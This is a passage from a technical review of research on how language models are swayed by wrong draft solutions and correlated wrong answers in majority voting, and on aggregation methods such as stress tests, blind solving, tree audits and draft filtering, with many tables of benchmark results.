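| (8 × 6) ÷ (4 − 2) | 24 | 1 |
| (8 × 6) ÷ (4 × 2) | 6 | 1 |
| (8 ÷ 4) × (6 × 2) | 24 | 5 |

The expressions at distance 1 change only the plus sign. The one at distance 5 changes all three operations and swaps the 6 and the 4. An answer at a small distance can be right or wrong, so distance measures resemblance but not quality.

Cheng and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from each wrong draft, both when the models had read it and when they had not. Across the models tested, the answers given after reading the draft were significantly closer to it. The same was true when models read two drafts and the distance was measured to the nearer one, when the prompt no longer invited models to reuse sound ideas, and even when the prompt said that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models follow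 the draft's line of calculation as well as imitating its wording.

That conclusion is plausible, but the measure supports only part of it, because it compares final expressions and not the thinking that led to them. The average distance can fall because many answers move slightly toward the draft, or because a few are exact copies of it while the rest are unaffected. Some closeness is also desirable, since changing one sign in a nearly correct draft is a good way to solve the puzzle.

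### When the model rejects the draft

If drag were only a failure to notice errors, it should vanish once the model has noticed them. The prompt asked for a verdict on each draft, so Cheng and colleagues could pick out the runs with one wrong draft in which the model had called it incorrect. The table compares accuracy in those runs with accuracy from the problem alone. (The figures without a draft leave out problems on which the model never rejected the draft, so some differ slightly from those above.)

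| Model | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, draft rejected | GPQA Diamond, no draft | GPQA Diamond, draft rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1% | 72.1% | 50.8% | 56.5% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.5% | 64.3% | 57.9% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.3% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.2% | 33.9% | 44.8% | 25.0% |

After rejecting the draft, the Nemotron models did about as well as they did without a draft, or better. GPT-OSS-20B still did far worse than it did without a draft, even though it had correctly rejected the one it was given.

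Counting only the runs in which a model rejects a wrong draft makes the model look more accurate than it is. A model often finds the error in a draft because it has already seen how to solve the problem, so the runs in which it rejects the draft are also those in which it was likely to succeed. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts from scratch, then makes 16 attempts with a wrong draft. In eight of them it sees the right method, rejects the draft and gets seven right. In the other eight it accepts the draft and gets none right. Its accuracy is 88% when it rejects the draft, but the draft has lowered its accuracy over all 16 attempts from 50% to 44%.

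Nemotron's gains may therefore come from the selection, so they do not show that a wrong draft helps. GPT-OSS-20B's losses are stronger evidence, because they occurred even though the selection should have raised its score.

The selection effect should be smaller in the Game of 24, because a model can use simple arithmetic to tell that a draft is wrong, without knowing a solution. After rejecting a draft, GPT-OSS-20B did about as well as it did without one (79.0% against 78.5%), while Nemotron-32B did 3.4 points worse and Qwen3-32B 8.0 points worse. The new answers still generally resembled the draft more than answers written without one did. So a model can stay close to a rejected draft without losing much accuracy, at least on a puzzle where it can easily test each new attempt.

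Something similar happens within a single run of thinking, where reasoning models often write one solution and then try others. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, compared the initial solution with the later ones in five open models. Their figures for AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond imply that when the initial solution was wrong, the later ones corrected it in only about 1% to 8% of cases. Much of this may reflect the difficulty of the problems, since the comparison did not include fresh attempts. They also inserted remarks pointing out an early error while Qwen3-8B was reasoning. During its initial solution, the model properly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, 64.2% of its responses were "fake" corrections, which changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic.

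A model may commit to a failing approach within a short stretch of its reasoning. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed attempts by Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue 16 times from each. In the examples shown, the model often recovered from the early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. A model probably sticks more closely to its own text when continuing it than to a draft in the prompt, so these results apply to approaches inherited from a draft only by analogy.

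### The length of the prompt

In Farmanfarmaian's all-wrong sets, prompts averaged 18,722 tokens with four candidates and 218 with the problem alone. To test whether the loss of accuracy depended on relevant content, Farmanfarmaian replaced the candidates with solutions to other problems of about the same length. Accuracy was 29.1% with no candidates, 17.3% with the real wrong candidates and 12.7% with the off-topic solutions. The off-topic solutions lowered accuracy by 16.4 points (95% interval 9.1 to 24.1). The 4.5-point difference between real and off-topic candidates could be due to chance.

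This test shows that a loss can occur without relevant content, but not that length alone is enough to cause one, because the prompt still described the off-topic solutions as attempts at the current problem and still displayed four answers to copy. Of the 192 wrong outputs, 104 matched one of those answers, even though the answers belonged to different problems. Some of these matches may be artefacts of first-answer scoring, which would also make the loss look larger than it was.

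Unrelated text seems to hurt small models. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of two Qwen3-4B models by nearly 10% on three mathematics benchmarks. Larger models are less affected. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant context changed the average accuracy of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B by about 2 points at most, although it flipped individual answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the change was never more than 0.6 points, whereas a single wrong draft lowered the same model's accuracy by 8 to 25 points in the tests by Cheng and colleagues.

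Results with correct drafts also show that a draft's content mattered much more than its length in those experiments. Both correct and wrong drafts lengthen the prompt, but a correct one raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 58.6% to 76.8%, while a wrong one lowered it to 20.5%.

Length could still act indirectly by shortening the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models write shorter reasoning when irrelevant material surrounds a problem. Qwen3-4B's much shorter responses to sets with no correct candidate fit this pattern, but the request to work from existing solutions may also have shortened them.

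Of the three explanations, copying has the firmest support, because the substitution test changed only the displayed answer and the output changed with it. But a copied mistake often replaces another mistake, so high matching rates overstate how much copying lowers accuracy. An inherited approach would better explain why GPT-OSS-20B fails at competition problems after correctly rejecting a draft, but no test of this explanation has been as well controlled. Prompt length probably contributes to the accuracy lost when a 4-billion-parameter model reads 18,000 tokens, but very little when a larger model reads one short draft.

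### Newer models

The commercial models in the main experiment date from 2025. No published study seems to have compared the accuracy of late-2026 frontier models with and without a wrong draft, so the size of the effect in them is unknown. Several related measurements suggest that newer models still show the effect.

For software repair, *FC-SWE* (2026) compared retrying with the failed attempt and feedback on it against retrying independently. Including the failed attempt and feedback lowered the success rate from 13.7% to 11.6% for the base model, and from 18.6% to 15.7% after standard reinforcement learning. Including them helped only when the training taught the model to recover from failed attempts.

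*SecondChance* (2026) tested whether agents could recover from an error made partway through a task. Without help, no model, including GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in more than 21% of runs in any of the three test environments. This problem differs from solving a self-contained question with a wrong draft in view, and the recovery rates do not measure how much the record of the error contributed to the failures.

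The closest test on recent models used rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters spell out a word or phrase. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) started from points where Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max had settled on a wrong answer but had also noticed evidence against it. Each model then continued with either its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a standard statement of the evidence.

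Removing the reasoning cut the share of runs that kept the wrong answer from 56.7% to 25.0% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and from 47.7% to 9.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max. Right answers increased much less, from 6 to 11 out of 60 and from 5 to 7 out of 44. As with the small Qwen model on competition problems, most runs that dropped the wrong answer gave another wrong one. Removing the reasoning also led the models to change some answers that had been right.

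## When most candidates agree on the same wrong answer

When several wrong candidates agree, their answer looks confirmed, as 82 does with its two votes in the divisor example. Voting relies on wrong answers being scattered, but wrong answers from one model often agree because the samples share the same training. A faulty shortcut that appears in one sample is likely to appear in others.

### When more votes make things worse

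Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, reduce the problem to one number. Let p be the chance that a sample is right, and k the share of wrong samples that fall on the commonest wrong answer. The right answer's expected lead over its strongest rival, as a share of the votes, is then

p − k(1 − p)

Right answers always coincide. Wrong answers can win the vote only if they coincide too, and k measures how much they do.

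Suppose that p = 0.40. If k = 0.3, the commonest wrong answer gets 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18 of the votes and the margin is +0.22. If k = 0.8, it gets 0.48 and the margin is −0.08. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but extra samples help in one and hurt in the other:

| Samples | Vote is right, k = 0.3 | Vote is right, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 25 | 93% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99% | 20% |
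| 400 | over 99% | 4% |

(These are approximations that break ties at random and assume that the other wrong answers are too rare to win.)

Shen and Yao prove in general that if a wrong answer has an expected lead of d per vote over the right one, the chance that the right answer gets more of n votes is at most exp(−nd²/2), which shrinks to zero as n grows. The proof treats the votes on a given problem as independent. The samples are all drawn from the model's same answer probabilities for that problem, so a hundred more of them identify its most likely answer more reliably without adding evidence that this answer is right.

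*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that no voting rule can guard against both a wrong minority and a slight wrong majority if it uses only the final answers and treats all voters and all answers alike. With five votes, this is because the rule must treat a three-to-two split the same way whichever side is right.

To measure k, Shen and Yao drew 20 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a general exam with up to ten options per question. On many of the questions where the vote was wrong, every wrong sample had the same answer. These questions overstate the typical k, because a vote is more likely to fail when wrong answers agree. Also, k cannot fall below one third on a question with four options, because only three of them are wrong.

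### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, but their wrong answers are more often the same. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without written reasoning. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain the result. Both models, in both modes, answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, as did four other models.

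The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives the wrong answer 82 three times and the wrong answer 22 twice, then 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 of the 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs match, which gives 0.40. The table shows this measure for Qwen3-8B and the share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were right.

| Benchmark | Wrong answers match, reasoning off | Wrong answers match, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
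|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

Matching also rose on all five benchmarks for the 32B model. Only six of the ten increases are individually distinguishable from zero, so the evidence is mainly that all ten are in the same direction. Because a reasoning model may err only on harder problems, where mistakes might cluster anyway, Althoubi also compared the two modes on problems that both got wrong at least twice. Matching still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data, by a median of 0.124.

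Reasoning thus makes a wrong majority more likely on problems that the model mostly gets wrong, but it also makes such problems much less common. Their share fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over both models and all benchmarks. When only a minority of samples was right, the vote still found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models. That difference fits the theory but could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

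Althoubi tried to improve on plain voting by giving confident samples more weight. The seven weighting schemes used signals such as the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words. Across eight model settings and five benchmarks, none of the 280 comparisons with plain voting showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. Before correction, five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance alone.

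The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. In the other 1,010 decisions it was right 56.3% of the time, so it may have helped slightly, but it changed too few answers to matter. Confidence also seems to predict correctness poorly once a model has reasoned its way to an answer. When Althoubi fitted six signals together, a higher answer probability was associated with a lower chance of being correct in all four reasoning models. These tests cover only weighting, so a method that discards low-confidence samples might do better.

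### One trace per answer, then a stress test

Repetition also sways a model that reads the candidates. In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) had small open models choose among candidate solutions, then choose again with an exact copy of a rival solution added. The models abandoned 56.2% of their wrong choices and 18.9% of their right ones, compared with 44.2% and 11.7% when they saw the original prompt again.

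Their method first removes this pressure and then uses it as a test:

1. Three different models solve the problem three times each. If each model has a clear favourite answer and the three favourites agree, the system returns that answer.
2. Otherwise, it groups the solutions by final answer and keeps one reasoning trace for each distinct answer, up to four. An answer with six supporters now takes up no more of the prompt than an answer with one.
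3. A model rewrites the traces in the same plain prose, under instructions to preserve the reasoning, equations, length and answer. This reduces the advantage of a trace whose style the deciding models happen to prefer.
4. Each of the three models reads the rewritten traces and chooses an answer, or none. If they agree, the system returns their choice.
5. If they disagree, each model decides again with its own choice in the minority: one trace for the answer it chose and two for the strongest rival. When the rival has only one trace, the system reverses the order of the candidates instead.
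6. An answer wins if at least one model chose it both times and more than half of the models chose it the second time. Failing that, the system uses the majority of the first choices or, if there is none, the total over both passes.

In the divisor problem, step 2 would leave one trace each for 82, 22 and 103, so 82 would no longer appear twice. A model that then chose 103 would have to keep that answer despite two traces for 82.

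Lee and colleagues tested the method on 220 competition problems, using every trio from four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Placing the chosen answer in the minority overturned 59.8% of wrong choices and 19.1% of right ones. Where the models disagreed, 30.3% of their first choices were right, compared with 46.9% of the choices that were not overturned.

Much of that signal comes from asking twice, since choices that stayed the same after a plain repeat were right 40.6% of the time. On these disputed problems, the system's final accuracy was 37.6% without a second pass, 39.2% with a plain repeat and 41.6% with the added pressure.

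The evidence for rewriting the traces is weaker. Rewriting improved the models' choices in eight of twelve settings and worsened them in three. On problems that went past step 1, it raised the system's accuracy from 61.3% to 63.4%. Both versions showed one trace per answer, so this comparison does not measure how much balancing the number of traces per answer contributes.

Overall accuracy ranged from 74.2% to 78.3% depending on the trio, compared with 70.1% to 74.4% for a vote over all the samples, which used slightly more tokens. The method recovered 53.6% of the right answers voting had missed and kept 98.4% of those voting had found. It is unknown whether it would do as well outside mathematics or with larger models.

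### Solving without seeing the candidates

Shen and Yao propose the simpler protection of hiding the candidates from the models that settle the dispute. Suppose that the correct answer leads some wrong answer by a margin of m among a group of solvers, and that each solver, when shown the wrong answer, copies it with probability g. By their formula, the margin becomes (1 − g)m − g. If m = 0.22, the wrong answer takes the lead once g exceeds about 18%.

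The method starts with one small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, and records its answer partway through its reasoning, once it is confident enough, and its final answer. If they agree, the system returns that answer. If they differ, three outside models (DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini) solve the problem from the question alone. Their votes decide between the two answers, or replace both if at least two of the three agree on a different answer.

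Letting a model compare the two attempts instead worked badly. Qwen3-8B preferred its final answer more than 95% of the time, even though the prompt did not identify which answer was which. On MuSR, a set of questions about short stories, it never chose the earlier answer when only that one was right. The three outside models recovered only 5.6% of those earlier answers, probably one of 18, when they read both reasoning traces. Giving them summaries of equal length raised the figure to 33.3%, but they then rejected more correct final answers.

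With blind solving, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 70.8% to 73.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.5% to 75.0% for Qwen3-8B, but the system used about 2.6 times as many tokens. Qwen3-4B's reported improvement on GPQA Diamond was 8.6 points, or 17 questions, yet the system called the outside models on only about four questions, so most of that improvement must have come from something else, such as a difference between runs. Without GPQA, the average gains are 2.1 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B.

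It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from blindness and how much from stronger helpers. When three new samples from Qwen3-8B replaced the outside models, accuracy on the disputed questions fell from 53.9% to 19.2% on one benchmark that requires combining facts and from 54.7% to 24.5% on another. Shen and Yao attribute this to shared errors, but one of the outside models, Llama 3.3 70B, is also far larger than Qwen3-8B. They do not compare their system with giving every question to the best outside model. There is better evidence for blindness in their comparison with a rival system, in which the same four models answered every question, read one another's answers, revised and then voted. The rival system scored 1.3 and 1.0 points lower on average and used more tokens.

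The trigger is a serious limitation for a builder worried about wrong majorities, because a model that keeps the same wrong answer throughout its reasoning never sets off the check. A split vote could be the trigger instead, but Shen and Yao did not test that.

### Comparing the reasoning itself

Blind solving discards the candidates' work, including a correct solution that only one of them found. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep that work but show an auditor model only the places where the candidates differ. Their system splits each solution into steps and merges steps with nearly the same meaning to form a tree. At each fork, the auditor reads the shared steps so far and the next few steps on each branch, then picks a branch. It continues until it reaches an answer.

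In the divisor problem, candidates 1 and 3 could share the factorisation and then split into two branches, one checking only powers of 3 and the other checking all ten products. The auditor would compare those two steps directly. The two candidates that answer 82 made different mistakes, so they would probably be on different branches, and their agreement would no longer count as support for 82.

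On GSM8K, the auditor recovered 65.4% of the right answers that voting had missed and kept 97.3% of those that voting had found. A judge that read whole solutions recovered 6.7% and kept 89.6%. The auditor also used fewer tokens, 973 per problem compared with 1,762. On the harder AMC problems, the auditor recovered 81.8% and the whole-solution judge recovered 72.7%, but these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 11 problems. The candidates came from small, older models, and Yang and colleagues had trained the auditor not to follow the majority. Auditing helps little when all the candidates make the same mistake at the same step, because the tree then never forks.

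Land's judge for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles takes the opposite approach and reads everything, in prompts of 30,000 to 80,000 tokens. Land first tried a judge that checked each candidate's logic, but a solution can be logical and still rest on a rule that fits only the examples. Another version looked for ideas that recurred across candidates, which favored the largest group of similar candidates.

In the final version, candidates with identical answers appear separately, so the judge can see how many agree. The judge gets no instruction to favour or distrust the majority. Its prompt includes a warning that the test puzzle often contains something new that the solutions handle badly, and a request for two answers, since the benchmark allows two guesses. The system solved seven more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote would have, and judging accounted for 13% of its cost.

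Land's success with full traces seems to conflict with Shen and Yao's failure. The strength of the judge may explain the difference. Land used GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which could solve many of the puzzles itself and so could check the candidates against its own solutions. But the tasks also differed, and neither study tested strong and weak judges on the same candidates.

### What a majority is still worth

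Despite these failures, agreement is one of the best low-compute signs that an answer is right. In Qwen3-8B's reasoning runs on MATH-500, a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time, according to Althoubi's figures. On the other four benchmarks together, the figure is about 81%. Adding five other signals gave no average improvement on those benchmarks. In Lee and colleagues' tests, voting found the right answer in about 86% of the cases where at least one sample had it.

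A large majority is usually right but less reliable on multiple-choice science questions. Althoubi cites a study by Kaihua Ding in which, when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer to a GPQA Diamond question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Some of that agreement reflected the options' position rather than their content.

A method that overrules majorities improves on plain voting when it recovers a correct minority answer and does worse when it overturns a correct majority. Dividing the recovery rate by the overturn rate gives the break-even number of correct majorities per correct minority. Above that number, plain voting would be better. The table includes two competing methods that Lee and colleagues tested. In one, the models approve or reject each candidate, and in the other, the answer comes from the model whose own samples agree most.

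| Method | Right minority answers recovered | Right majority answers kept | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test by Lee and colleagues | 53.6% | 98.4% | 34 |
| Approval of each candidate | 40.0% | 89.1% | 3.7 |
| Most self-consistent model | 11.2% | 96.4% | 3.1 |
| Tree audit by Yang and colleagues, GSM8K | 65.4% | 97.3% | 24 |
| Tree audit by Yang and colleagues, AMC | 81.8% | 91.7% | 9.8 |

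In Lee and colleagues' problems, the majority was right about six times as often as a minority was. That ratio is above the break-even point of both rival methods, and for every trio of models, both did worse than voting. Right majorities are even more common on easier problems, so a method must keep nearly all of them to be worth using.

This is a good reason to intervene only when there is disagreement. Lee and colleagues intervene when models disagree, and Shen and Yao when stages of reasoning disagree. However, this leaves unanimous answers unchecked, including wrong ones.

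## Choosing which candidates to show and in what form

Anyone showing a model earlier attempts must decide how many to show, which model should write them, where to put them in the prompt, and how much of each to keep. These choices affect how likely the prompt is to contain something useful and how much wrong material surrounds it.

### How many candidates

A larger set is more likely to contain a right answer, but also more likely to leave it outnumbered. Suppose that each attempt at a problem is right 30% of the time, independently of the others:

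| Candidates shown | None right | Some right, but fewer than half | At least half right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 49% | 0% | 51% |
| 4 | 24% | 41% | 35% |
| 8 | 6% | 75% | 19% |

Showing the model eight candidates instead of two eliminates most of the sets in which every candidate is wrong, but the right answer is then usually in the minority. Whether eight is better depends on how well the model can pick out a right candidate among wrong ones.

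When Cheng and colleagues gave models a mix of right and wrong drafts, even the stronger open models had trouble on science and code questions if wrong drafts outnumbered right ones. Nemotron-32B scored 66.8% on GPQA Diamond with no drafts in the prompt, 49.4% with one wrong draft, and 37.2% with two. For such questions, showing eight candidates could be worse than showing two. The risk seems smaller in competition mathematics, since the 4-billion-parameter model tested by Farmanfarmaian made good use of a single right candidate among four.

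The best number of candidates also depends on the model reading them. On the MATH benchmark, Li, Feng and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B aggregated best with five candidates and did slightly worse with more, probably because it struggled with the longer prompt. GPT-4o mini kept improving as the set grew, and so did voting with either model. When GPT-4o mini had to pick one candidate by its number instead of writing a new solution, it did slightly worse with larger sets.

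Extra candidates help little if they are nearly identical. With Llama 3 8B, Li, Feng and colleagues got better results as they raised the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are, from 0.2 to 1.0. Above 1.0, the attempts became too poor. The researchers also tried varying the prompt or asking for solutions in different languages. With three candidates from Gemma 2 9B, aggregation on grade-school problems scored between 89.2% and 89.6% whichever method they used, so ordinary sampling seems to be enough.

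Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, also found no ideal number of samples. Between 6 and 30, adding more sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. For sets too long for one prompt, they used a window containing three copies of the merged answer so far and three new samples. This worked at least as well as showing all the samples at once. The copies are meant to bias the model toward the merged answer, which is sensible if that answer is right. But the experiments with duplicated solutions showed that repetition can also make a wrong answer persuasive.

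### Two solutions at a time

The physics olympiad agent in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* never shows the model more than two solutions at once. It runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and a human grader gave it full marks in all five runs.

The raw solutions were less reliable. On each of two parts of the exam's second problem, 5 of the 20 were wrong, all with the same extra minus sign. In the first of these parts, the sign turned a force that pushes a mass away from the centre into one that pulls it back. Yichen Huang, who built the agent, suspects that the error comes from training on too many spring problems, where the minus sign is correct. Whenever the agent merged a solution with the right sign and one with the wrong sign, the new solution had the right sign.

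Voting does poorly on such errors because the wrong answers all agree. Suppose that each attempt is right 75% of the time, as on these two parts, that attempts are independent, and that merging always succeeds when either solution is right. The chances of getting both parts right are then:

| Method | One part right | Both parts right |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 75% | 56% |
| Vote over four attempts, ties broken at random | 84% | 71% |
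| Two attempts, merged | 94% | 88% |
| Four attempts, merged in pairs and then once more | 99.6% | 99% |

The third row is close to Huang's rough estimate that a lighter agent, which merges only two solutions per part, would get the whole problem right about 90% of the time.

Little data supports the assumption that merging always succeeds. Each part had five wrong solutions, so the agent can have merged a right solution with a wrong one at most ten times across the two parts. A disputed sign is also easier to settle than a disagreement over which theorem applies. The exam took place seven months before the model's release, so the model may have seen the problems in training. Huang also did not compare merging in pairs, which takes seven calls per part, with showing the model all four solutions at once, which would take five. The results therefore support showing the model conflicting solutions,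 but they don't establish that two is the right number.

### Which model should write the candidates

If one model's attempts share the same mistakes, it seems natural to add attempts from other models. In a method called *Mixture-of-Agents*, several models (the proposers) each answer the question, and an aggregator model writes a new answer from theirs. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that a larger and more diverse group of proposers gave better results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers to everyday requests with reference answers.

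Li, Lin and colleagues repeated the test with the same six open models and found the opposite. The mixture won 59.1% of comparisons, while six samples from the best proposer, WizardLM-2-8x22B, won 65.7% with the same aggregator. The researchers suggest that the earlier test may have drawn its single-proposer samples from a weaker model.

They then tried 13 mixtures of six candidates from three small models, one general, one for code and one for mathematics. The general model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, was the aggregator.

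| Candidates | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | Code reasoning (CRUXEval) | Mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the task, no aggregation | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Six from the best mixture for the task | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six from the best model for the task | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

Six samples from one model beat every mixture, even though the middle row shows the best mixture for each task, chosen with hindsight. For code and mathematics, the best mixture was also worse than asking the specialist once, which the last two rows alone don't show. In mathematics, the generalist did worse after reading six of the specialist's attempts than the specialist did in a single attempt. When the specialist merged its own attempts, it reached 69.8%, which is hardly an improvement given the extra computation.

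To separate the quality of the candidates from their diversity, Li, Lin and colleagues varied the sampling temperature as well as the mixture, which gave about 70 combinations per benchmark. They measured quality, q, by the average accuracy of the proposers. For diversity, d, they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains. They then fitted the accuracy after aggregation, t, to a straight-line formula:

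t = αq + βd + γ

Quality and diversity are on the same scale, so each coefficient is the change in accuracy, in points, when that measure rises by one standard deviation.

| Benchmark | Quality (α) | Diversity (β) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CRUXEval | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Quality and diversity both help, but quality matters more on all three benchmarks. Together they explain about 70% to 77% of the variation. The exact coefficients depend on these three models, whose abilities differ widely. Among models of nearly equal ability, adding diversity would lower quality less, so diversity should matter more.

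Li, Lin and colleagues mixed candidates from Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are almost equally accurate on MMLU-Redux (66.2% and 66.4%). With Qwen as the aggregator, three candidates from each model gave 70.7%, six from Qwen gave 69.0%, and six from Llama gave 71.3%. Llama's candidates may have worked best because Qwen detects another model's mistakes better than its own. If so, it may be enough for the aggregator to be a different model from the proposer, but they did not test this by swapping the two roles.

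They also added a second model after aggregating 30 Qwen samples. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding a coding model about 5 points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 points. The safest default is therefore to sample the strongest model available and add another only if it is about as good at the task. These models are all small or old, and current models may be less affected by a weaker model's answers.

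### Where the problem and the draft go

Language models tend to use the beginning and end of a long prompt more than the middle. Cheng and colleagues tried to use this tendency to reduce the influence of a wrong draft. Their standard prompt gave the instructions first, then the problem, the draft and a short reminder. The rearranged prompt gave the problem first, then the instructions for checking, the draft, and the instructions for writing a new solution. The table shows accuracy with one wrong draft, before and after the change.

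| Model | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | CRUXEval-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% → 53.6% | 35.7% → 42.5% | 81.0% → 55.5% |
| Nemotron-32B | 65.5% → 73.8% | 49.4% → 50.0% | 53.7% → 52.8% |
| Nemotron-7B | 54.2% → 52.4% | 35.3% → 37.6% | 35.3% → 32.8% |

The new order helped the two larger models in mathematics and GPT-OSS-120B in science, but it never restored the accuracy the models had without a draft. On code questions it made all three models worse, and GPT-OSS-120B lost 25.5 points.

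Cheng and colleagues call the change partly helpful and do not explain that loss. It is much larger than the other two on the same benchmark, so something besides the draft's influence may be involved, such as a problem with the answer format. The change also split the instructions in two, so even the gains may not come from the position of the problem or the draft. A builder can easily try the rearranged prompt, but should test it on the actual task and model before adopting it.

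The test used a single draft, so it does not show how to order several. Shuffling the drafts for each call at least prevents one from always having the best position.

### Cleaning the drafts

Instead of moving a wrong draft, a builder can have the model improve it first. Cheng and colleagues compared two ways of doing this.

In the first, *revising*, the model reads the problem and a draft, then writes a corrected version. In a second call, the model reads the problem and the corrected version, then solves the problem.

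The second, *filtering*, takes three steps:

1. The model sees only the problem and writes a plan: the approach, common pitfalls and a checklist for testing an answer. The instructions forbid it to solve the problem or give any intermediate results.
2. It reads the problem, the plan and the draft, and copies out only the correct and useful steps that fit the plan, each with a short explanation.
3. It reads the problem and these steps, and writes a new solution.

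In the divisor problem, a plan might be to factorise 9!, rule out the factors that cannot give a last digit of 1, and check every product of the rest. Filtering candidate 1 against this plan should keep the factorisation and the exclusion of 2 and 5, but drop the incomplete list of products and the answer 82.

The table shows results with one wrong draft. Neither method's final call asks the model to check the draft, so the fair baseline is the column where the model gets the uncleaned draft and isn't asked to check it.

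| Model and task | No draft | Raw draft, with check | Raw draft, no check | Revised | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4% | 65.5% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 20.5% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 58.2% | 35.7% | 38.2% | 46.9% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 34.2% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, CRUXEval-I | 75.8% | 54.9% | 54.0% | 65.4% | 62.9% |

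Cheng and colleagues call filtering the more robust method. They argue that the wrong draft influences the model as it revises, so deep errors remain in the new version. The plan comes from a call whose prompt does not include the draft, so it gives the model an independent standard for judging each step.

Their full results for six models and eight tasks only partly support this. Filtering beat the uncleaned draft in all 48 comparisons and beat revising in 33. Its lead over revising comes from the four tasks that are not mathematics contests, where it won 21 of 24 comparisons. On the four contests, each method won 12. For GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, revising was better in seven of the eight contest comparisons.

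Nemotron-32B's 92.0% is well above its score with no draft, but good steps from the wrong draft may not explain the gain. With two wrong drafts, the filtered score was 79.5%, slightly below the score with none. The filtered version also gave the model extra calls to think about the problem, and a reasoning model may well work out the solution while judging which steps are correct. Cheng and colleagues did not run a control in which the model writes a plan and then solves the problem without any draft. Such a control would show how much of the gain comes from the draft.

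In 29 of the 48 comparisons, the model did worse with a filtered wrong draft than with no draft. If every candidate were wrong, a builder would therefore usually do better, and spend less, by discarding them all. Filtering makes sense because real sets also contain correct candidates, and nobody knows which ones they are. The published tests cover only wrong drafts, so they don't show how often filtering removes a correct step from a correct draft.

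Cleaning at least doubles the compute required, which grows with the number of drafts. With one cleaning call per draft, four drafts take five calls to revise and solve, or six to filter and solve, in addition to the four calls used to write them. Processing several drafts in one call uses less compute but often makes the cleaning worse.

### Shorter versions of long attempts

Several long attempts may not fit in one prompt. The simplest remedy is to truncate them, but the model may then trust a conclusion whose argument is missing. The aggregation prompt in *SPIRAL* (2026) therefore warns the model that solutions may be truncated and instructs it to use only claims the visible text supports.

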